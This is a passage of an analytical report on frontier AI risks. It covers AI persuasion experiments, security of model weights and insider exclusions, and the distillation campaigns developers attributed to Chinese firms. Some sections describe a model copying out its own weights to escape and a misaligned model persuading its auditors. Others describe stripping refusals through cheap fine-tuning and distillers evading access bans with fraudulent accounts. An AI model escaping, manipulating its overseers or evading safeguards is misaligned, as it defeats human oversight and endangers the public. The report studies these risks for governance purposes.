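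The study is also hard to connect to the capability level it is meant to inform. In November 2025 Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical levels. But Google's framework gives no figure for a "substantial" change of belief, so readers cannot calculate how close the model came. The results show that in some settings the model can influence people more than a set of cards can, which is a much lower standard than severe harm.

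### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) uses a more demanding comparison, testing AI models against people who were good at persuasion and had money at stake. The preprint, by researchers from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, was first published in June 2026 and later revised. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

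In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal before and after a conversation with either a human or an AI, without knowing which. The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a neutral chat about something else.

| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
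| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models from four companies | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

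The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The top performers in each expert group could also win up to £1,000. No human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and persuaders who made more claims generally changed more minds. However, the limit changed both speed and length, so the experiment does not prove that the drop in claims made the AI less persuasive.

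False claims appeared to persuade people about as well as true ones, and participants were almost no more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of its claims were wrong. This is a problem for any definition that separates rational persuasion from manipulation. A model that gives someone a large number of plausible facts, a few of them invented, looks to that person like a well-informed advocate. Under Google's definition, the model would be manipulative if it misrepresented the facts deliberately, but the effect would be much the same if the errors were accidental.

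The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, though a decision about £1 is weak evidence about larger donations or votes.

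Most of the change in attitudes had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it is still useful evidence that one conversation can have a small effect on attitudes months later.

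On OpenAI's 2023 scale, a model that beats elite debaters has clearly passed the level of ordinary human writing. It is harder to say whether it has reached High, the level of a national campaigner, because a campaigner's influence depends on fame and access as well as argument. The experiment also provided an audience of paid volunteers, who spent a median of 14 minutes in a conversation, whereas a real campaign would have to find such people itself.

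### A hypothetical campaign

This example is invented, apart from the two attitude shifts, which come from Hackenburg and colleagues. A campaign wants to help one of two candidates in an electorate of 10 million people, all of whom vote. It sends an invitation to chat with an AI to 20% of them, and 5% of those who get one finish a full conversation. Each point of change in attitude raises a person's chance of voting for the candidate by half a percentage point. The number of votes gained is then:

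votes = electorate × reach × attention × attitude shift × conversion into votes

| Step | Conversations months before the vote | Conversations just before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| People who get an invitation | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| People who finish a conversation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average shift remaining on election day | 1.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Votes gained | 950 | 6,450 |

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the early campaign moves it by 1,900 votes (0.02% of the electorate) and the late one by 12,900 (0.13%). Neither shift would change the outcome of most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

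The 95% range for the surviving effect is wide, from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which would mean between 200 and 1,650 votes for the early campaign. The share of people who finish a conversation matters at least as much, because if only 0.5% of those invited did so, every result would be ten times smaller. The conversion into votes is a guess, and people probably hold their choice of candidate more firmly than their view of an unfamiliar policy. Repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading, which would make these estimates too low, but nobody has yet tested that at this scale.

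### Influence operations that developers have caught

The real operations that developers describe in their threat reports have also had limited reach. OpenAI's report of May 2024 covered five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel, that had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and fix computer code. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that provokes a policy response or violence.

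Anthropic described a more automated case in 2025. A commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The operators seem to have wanted a lasting presence more than a viral post, so counting viral posts may understate what they achieved.

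These figures measure exposure and engagement, which do not reliably indicate whether a post changed anyone's mind. The sample is also biased toward careless operations, because developers learn only about the operations they detect, and careless ones are easier to detect. Low reach among the known cases is good evidence that access to a model does not guarantee an audience, but it is poor evidence about the most skilled operators.

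Hackenburg and colleagues, citing Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 and other sources, write that political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The persuasion experiments are much more relevant to these conversations than to the fake articles of 2024. Private conversations would also leave fewer public posts for outsiders to find and count.

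### Political bias and election safeguards

A general-purpose chatbot already has the audience that an influence operation lacks. Suppose that 5 million of the 10 million voters in the example ask their usual chatbot about the election, and that a slight slant in its answers, intended or not, moves them by an average of one point. At the same conversion rate, that would produce 25,000 votes, nearly four times as many as the late campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that developers could gain political influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

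Developers test for this kind of slant separately from their severe-risk assessments. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily slanted. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. At that rate, a service that gives a billion replies a day would produce up to 100,000 such replies daily.

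Anthropic's test, published a month later, used pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A model did well if it put equal effort into both. Across 1,350 pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader, so the small differences at the top mean little, though Llama's lower score is harder to explain by grader bias.

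Neither test measures whether the answers change anyone's vote. A chatbot could pass Anthropic's test by writing equally persuasive material for both sides and still be a powerful tool for campaigns. If only one side used it, its effect would favor that side.

Election safeguards include refusals, usage rules and links to official information. Shortly after the 2024 US election, OpenAI reported that in the month before the vote ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates and had sent people to an official voting website in about a million replies. These counts show that the safeguards were running, but not how many harmful requests got through, which is the figure a risk assessment needs.

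### Monitoring instead of testing

OpenAI prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing for it beforehand. Its framework does not state the argument in full, but it seems to depend on four premises.

OpenAI has to assume that the harm comes mostly from how people use a model. The hypothetical campaign supports this, because the same model gained 950 or 6,450 votes depending on timing, and a larger audience would have multiplied either figure. But the model's persuasiveness also multiplies the result. Hacking depends on the user's choice of target too, yet OpenAI tests models for hacking before release.

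The argument also depends on pre-release tests being a poor guide to real manipulation. This premise is partly right, because Google's results differed by subject and country, and its participants made decisions with almost nothing at stake. But the UK experiment was sensitive enough to detect a difference of a few points between an AI and expert debaters, and to measure how much of the AI's lead depended on speed and length. Developers can therefore use such tests to check whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, even if the tests cannot predict an election result.

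Monitoring must also be able to detect the misuse. OpenAI can see thousands of linked accounts asking for political comments in the same style, which no test before release could reveal. It has more trouble seeing how the text is used afterwards, or telling whether a request for campaign arguments comes from a student or a hostile government. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned model, with no outside operator, could use persuasion on the people who audit it. A system built to find influence operations would probably miss that.

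Finally, there must be time to respond once somebody notices the problem. Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption when it recommends security for models at its manipulation level, citing "the lower velocity of harm" and the possibility of social defences as reasons not to adopt more expensive protection. This is plausible for propaganda that wears down trust over years, but much less so in the last week of an election campaign, when the effect of a conversation has little time to fade before people vote and the vote will rarely be repeated.

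The argument works well for the large, clumsy operations that developers have caught so far, but it does not justify having no threshold. Monitoring and testing are compatible, and OpenAI uses both to manage the risk of hacking. Testing a model before release could help the company decide how closely to monitor it, especially if it turned out to be far more persuasive than its predecessor. People running a campaign who expect OpenAI to close their accounts can also switch to a model that OpenAI does not monitor.

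## Theft of model weights

A developer cannot monitor a stolen copy of its model. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April 2026 never reached its weights, according to ai.rud.is. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off by closing one access route.

A thief can run the model on other machines, without the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200. Removing the refusals from a 2026 frontier model and running it would cost more, but far less than building the model.

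The large developers set no capability threshold for theft, because the damage depends on what the stolen model can do. Theft of a weak model would cost its owner money but would not help anyone make a virus. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each of its critical capability levels, and OpenAI covers theft in a chapter of its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its four risk categories.

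Theft still matters in its own right, because the harm may come years later. California's Senate Bill 53 treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for policymakers, would count any unauthorised exfiltration (copying out) of a covered model's weights. This seems the better rule, because a government that waits for an injury loses time it could have used to prepare.

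### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, sets out the usual scale for weight security. The scale sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. A system at security level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers of the third class and below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
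|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

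The steps between levels are uneven. A developer that moves from level 2 to level 3 has to stop attackers with 100 times as much money. From level 4 upwards, attackers also have legal protection at home and may be able to intercept communications, advantages that no criminal group can buy.

### What Google recommends

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale and adds a "2+" between the second and third levels.

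| Critical level | Recommended security | Reason for protection | Reason not to go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2+ | Some CBRN threats are hard to defend against | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The model could cause severe additional harm | The harm is slower and society can respond |
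| Accelerated AI research | 3 | A thief could move faster towards more powerful models | The speed comes from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous models | None given, despite the possible cost to innovation |

Level 2+ starts from RAND's second level and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's examples include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks, reviews of training data for tampering, and isolated environments for untrusted inputs. They also include a response team on duty at all hours and exercises that imitate advanced attackers.

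Google's reasoning on CBRN weapons holds only if the people who steal the weights are also the people who use them. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and whoever obtained them would need no hacking skill. Level 2+ should make such a theft harder, but Google does not claim that it would defeat RAND's third class of attacker. The reasoning on cyberattacks has a similar gap, because people can adapt to a theft only if somebody notices it, and a state that stole a hacking model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

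These levels are recommendations, and Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level rather than the specific measures in RAND's report, so outsiders have no list of measures to check. However, Google says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum.

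### Anthropic's standard and the insider exclusion

Anthropic secures its weights under ASL-3, the standard that also requires its classifiers. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had called for ASL-3 to include some defence against state-level attackers. The current standard is narrower. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes it as protection against most non-state attackers, such as criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes:

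- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders"

The February report lists ten notable controls. A second employee must approve a request for access to the weights, privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and employees' devices run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The weights fill several terabytes, so this can help a great deal. A thief could copy 2 terabytes in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. (These speeds are invented, and the report does not give Anthropic's limit.)

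Anthropic broadened the insider exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company who secretly work for a government. The amendment, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

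Anthropic's February report uses "sophisticated" insiders to mean people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The term refers to access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify. The approval rule is aimed at these insiders and makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop them.

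Critics objected that the definition of an insider might cover hundreds of people, including some outside Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Claude on their own clouds and also compete with Anthropic. If their executives and technicians count as insiders, the standard does not require Anthropic to stop a rival from copying the model. Anthropic could reply that vendors are not insiders, since its policy has dealt with them separately from its workforce. But to meet its standard, Anthropic would then have to protect the weights from the people who run the machines, which is much harder.

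The best defence of the amendment is that no company can easily stop theft by people who need the weights for their work. The excluded group would also be much smaller if "access" covered only people who can copy weights or work on them without extensive logging. Anthropic openly says that it would need to invest more to defend against sophisticated insiders and states. Admitting this gap is better than promising protection the company can't provide, but the timing of the amendment is hard to defend. When a company discovers a gap a week before a release, changing the standard is easier than closing the gap or delaying the release.

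Anthropic has since recommended stronger protections than it has in place itself. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi's blog thezvi, the 2026 rewrite recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's fourth security level. But ai.rud.is reports that the August Risk Report still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic wrote in the report that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop such attackers.

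The excluded group may also grow, because AI models now find zero-days in browsers and may soon let more groups build attacks that once needed a state's resources. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder because each new data centre adds places to attack and some providers' security is less mature. Theft also becomes more attractive as developers close easier routes to an unprotected model, such as training a copy on its answers.

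*Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work on a research environment cut off from outside networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much the isolation would slow its researchers, but had put little of that effort into the physical security to match. Its broader security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. Anthropic promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

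### OpenAI's protections

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes similar controls. The company encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, logs access, and requires approval from more than one person. It screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual internal activity, and limits how fast staff can send requests to unreleased models. Models run in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.

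The framework does not use RAND's levels or otherwise describe the attackers that these measures should stop. Readers can therefore compare its list of controls with Anthropic's, but not how strong the controls are meant to be. Anthropic has been more open about its limits, which makes it easier to criticise.

Two months after OpenAI published this description, the restrictions on outgoing connections failed during the test in which a model broke into Hugging Face. The failure is a reason to ask how often the default restrictions apply, though it does not show that anyone could have copied the weights, which OpenAI also protects in other ways.

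### What outsiders can check

OpenAI cites two kinds of formal assurance. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside accountant checks whether a company's stated controls operated over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification confirms that the company has a working system for managing security risks. Both can reveal a company that doesn't follow its own procedures, but they aren't designed to find out whether ten experienced hackers with $1 million could steal a frontier model.

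Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, come closer to answering that question. Google says it uses them to improve its infrastructure, and OpenAI uses both internal and external testers. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic wanted testers to imitate insiders and attacks through software suppliers, and proposed planting fake weights to detect intruders. But the risk documents do not include the testers' results, such as how far they got or how long the company took to notice. After fixing the flaws, a developer could release some of these results without helping attackers much.

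Developers have good reasons to keep unfixed weaknesses secret. Anthropic cited public safety as its reason for redacting an appendix of the February report. ai.rud.is found that the August report withholds caveats on six of the ten listed controls without identifying the six. Readers know that most of the controls have some limitation, but cannot tell whether it affects a minor system or the approval rule for the weights.

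Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the redactions and finds that the report generally represents the evidence clearly. The review covered Anthropic's argument about the model's behaviour and did not test whether the weights could be stolen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for their transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

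Outsiders can check the wording of a policy and how it has changed. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of its policy, which made the insider amendment easy to find. Outsiders can also confirm that a certificate exists, but they cannot check how well the controls work or whether a theft has already happened. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so nothing is visibly missing.

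### Known leaks and court cases

The clearest case of a leading developer losing control of its weights is the leak of Meta's first LLaMA models. Meta gave the models to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online, without needing to attack Meta's systems. The leak became known because that person wanted to share the weights, whereas a government or a criminal group would have kept them secret.

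The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The public had not known about the breach before the report.

Most trade-secret cases involve people who already had access. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them together. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding did not take model weights, but his conviction is strong evidence that insiders are a practical threat. A limit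 on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him, because text files are far smaller than a frontier model's weights.

xAI has made similar accusations. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly taking secrets about its Grok models, and a month later it sued OpenAI. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI, finding that it alleged misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI itself, and allowed xAI to file an amended version. The claims are much weaker evidence than Ding's conviction.

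### Developers that publish their weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, no one needs to steal them. Anyone can download them and do whatever a thief could, including removing the model's refusals. If theft is dangerous because it gives a model without safeguards to people who would misuse it, then publishing an equally capable model is at least as dangerous, because it gives everyone access.

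Developers can judge an open model on its inherent risk alone. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. It reported that even this version did not reach its High threshold. That is the right kind of test, but its result has to remain valid for years, because OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if somebody later finds a better way to train it.

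Open models also reduce the value of protecting closed ones. Google allows for a lower security level when a public model has similar abilities and weaker protection. A post on ai.rud.is says this has already happened for hacking and describes GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, as equal in capability to Mythos 5, but it gives no test results for the comparison. If the best open model were a year behind, a theft would give the thief up to a year's advantage, so security would be worth paying for even though similar weights would eventually be free.

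### A model that copies itself

A model could also copy out its own weights. Google says in its framework that its security measures protect against this, but acknowledges in a footnote that RAND did not specifically design its scale for this case. RAND classifies attackers by their staff and budget, and neither criterion fits a model that already works inside the company.

Such a model looks more like an insider. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code and run technical work, and the Roadmap mentions watching for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". A model with persistent access to systems that process weights would meet the definition of a sophisticated insider, except that it isn't human. A standard that excludes sophisticated insiders therefore offers little assurance in this case.

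Anthropic's February report separately assesses the danger that a model could steal its own weights. The model would have to send the weights to an outside server without anyone noticing, set up the software to run them, and pay for or steal enough computing power to keep running. Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring and on its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had no coherent hidden goals. It considers its special protections for the weights only a weak mitigating factor.

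Anthropic also argued that an escaped Opus 4.6 could do relatively little catastrophic harm, and that catching an escape attempt might reduce future risk more than a successful escape would increase it. thezvi rejects this reassurance for newer models. He doubts that Anthropic can reliably stop future attempts, and thinks it would be quite bad if its strongest internal model as of August, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, escaped. Anthropic points out that a copy on a poorly protected server would be easier for criminals to steal, which could lead to misuse even if the model failed to keep itself running.

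### When other developers have weaker security

Google argues that its recommended security levels will have "limited social utility" unless the entire frontier field adopts them. For example, if three developers with equally capable models each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. Cutting one developer's risk to 1% lowers that chance only to about 20%, while cutting all three developers' risk to 1% lowers it to about 3%. The careful developer may achieve even less if a single thief picks the easiest target.

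The example depends on the models being equally capable. If one developer's model is well ahead of the others, a thief can't get equivalent weights elsewhere, so securing them protects society for as long as the lead lasts. Defenders can use that time to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders. Security also prevents tampering with the developer's own models, which is useful whatever its competitors do.

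Google's argument supports common rules, but it does little to justify one company waiting to improve its security. If every developer may accept weaker security because its competitors have, none has to improve. The problem is most serious for automated AI research, where Google recommends level 4 but says the whole field must adopt it. The first developer to reach that capability threshold will probably be ahead of all the others, so its own security will matter most when they have the least reason to match it.

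## Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy many of a model's skills without its weights by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Securing the weights does not prevent it, because the competitor needs only the answers, which the developer sells to its customers.

### How distillation works

In this method, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. A team that already has a student model collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants and sends them to the teacher. It discards the bad replies and trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's reply, word by word, to the same prompt. If this works, the student also improves on similar prompts it has never seen.

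A useful set of answers can be small. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A student model can also learn from a stronger teacher model through reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. The teacher can provide the scores or create the tasks, so the student can learn from it without imitating its text. People copying a model particularly want the reasoning the teacher writes before an answer, because it shows the student how to reach one.

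The student model mostly learns the skills that the prompts exercise. According to Khaleej Times, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A distiller needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from, and ends up with an approximation. Someone who steals the weights gets the entire model, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about. Distillation is easier to notice than weight theft, however, because the questions usually pass through the developer's servers.

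### When developers call it an attack

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a rival distils their models without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, calls distillation illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale.

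A company that paid for Claude under its own name and trained a rival model on the answers would breach its contract without needing to deceive anyone. The disputed campaigns allegedly used false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraudulent whatever the purpose. They also evaded a regional ban, since Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access through large numbers of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

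Distillation itself is not illegal. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that US companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. It suggests that US laws against unauthorised computer access may fit better because the campaigns used fraudulent accounts, but that prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China.

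### The February 2026 disclosures

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its reply.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | Skills sought | Stated basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that matched its public product plans |
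| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive replies to avoid censorship | Metadata that led to specific researchers |

The three counts add up to about 16.55 million. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of that traffic, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

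The companies with larger shares did not necessarily gain more. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 30 times the number of answers that the Shanghai researchers selected, but a well-chosen set can improve a model more than a larger one full of near-duplicates. Some of MiniMax's 13 million replies may have been useless for training. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. The cleanest test would be to train the same student model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies can do with their own models and data.

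Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attributions, but outsiders cannot inspect the metadata behind them. The attribution to DeepSeek has the best corroboration. In a memorandum to the US House select committee on China dated February 12, OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers to hide where requests came from. The News quotes OpenAI as also saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs automatically. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also told the committee that Chinese developers had moved on from copying reasoning to longer processes that generate, clean and rank training data.

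According to Just Security, Google's threat intelligence group reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and said they had increased over the previous year. The three US companies have separate records, which makes a shared mistake less likely. But they are not entirely independent sources, because they share information about suspected copying and all compete with the companies they accuse.

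### Larger counts and official accusations

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and given new counts for five. The daily averages below are calculated from its figures.

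| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

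DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's two counts cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of these exchanges to serve their own customers, secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some for training. The practice also exposed customers' secrets to Anthropic, including working login details for a Russian government database. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning that it had already collected.

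However, the counts leave out some copying. SenseTime, another of the seven, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic could ban the accounts that produced them, but it cannot take back transcripts that a vendor has already sold. Requests are also hard to attribute to one company, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also sent requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

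US officials had meanwhile taken up the developers' complaint. In an April memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In July officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, CTV News reported. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so the model's answers could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training.

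*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, is the most detailed official accusation. It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. But some details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which others.

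The agencies recommend that developers watch for unusual accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could harm a legitimate customer mistaken for a copier, since that customer would not know why the model had become less reliable. Anthropic's measures include summarising Claude's reasoning, which makes it less useful for training, and requiring suspicious users to verify their identity.

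These defences may be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay to Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. That month Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it credited to a new design, so it still made some progress without the flagship.

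### Does copying spread dangerous abilities?

Anthropic presents distillation as a danger to the public as well as to its business. Its argument has four premises:

1. Distillation gives the student a substantial part of the teacher's ability.
2. That part includes abilities that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
3. The teacher's safeguards do not come with it.
4. People who would misuse the student can obtain it, either because its maker publishes the weights or because it supplies a government that would use it for attacks or surveillance.

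Sources disagree about the size of the gain. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The delay at Z.AI is evidence that copying matters, but a single anonymous account is not enough to establish that copying is the main factor.

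The evidence that copying transfers dangerous abilities is weaker. Anthropic reports that in its own research a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was. The result is plausible for hacking, which depends heavily on general coding skill, but in biology novices would still have to manage the laboratory work.

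Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills before the company released GLM-5.3, but Fable's cyber safeguards got in the way and they eventually gave up. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Safeguards designed to stop criminals can therefore also limit what a copier learns. Zhipu's persistence suggests that it did not expect general reasoning alone to provide the hacking skills it wanted. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the public.

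It is mostly true that a model copied through its answers lacks the original's safeguards. Like a stolen copy, the student model runs outside the developer's classifiers and monitoring. It might learn some refusals if they remain in the training data, and its maker can add other protections. Just Security refers to research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training, though how much probably depends on which answers the copier keeps.

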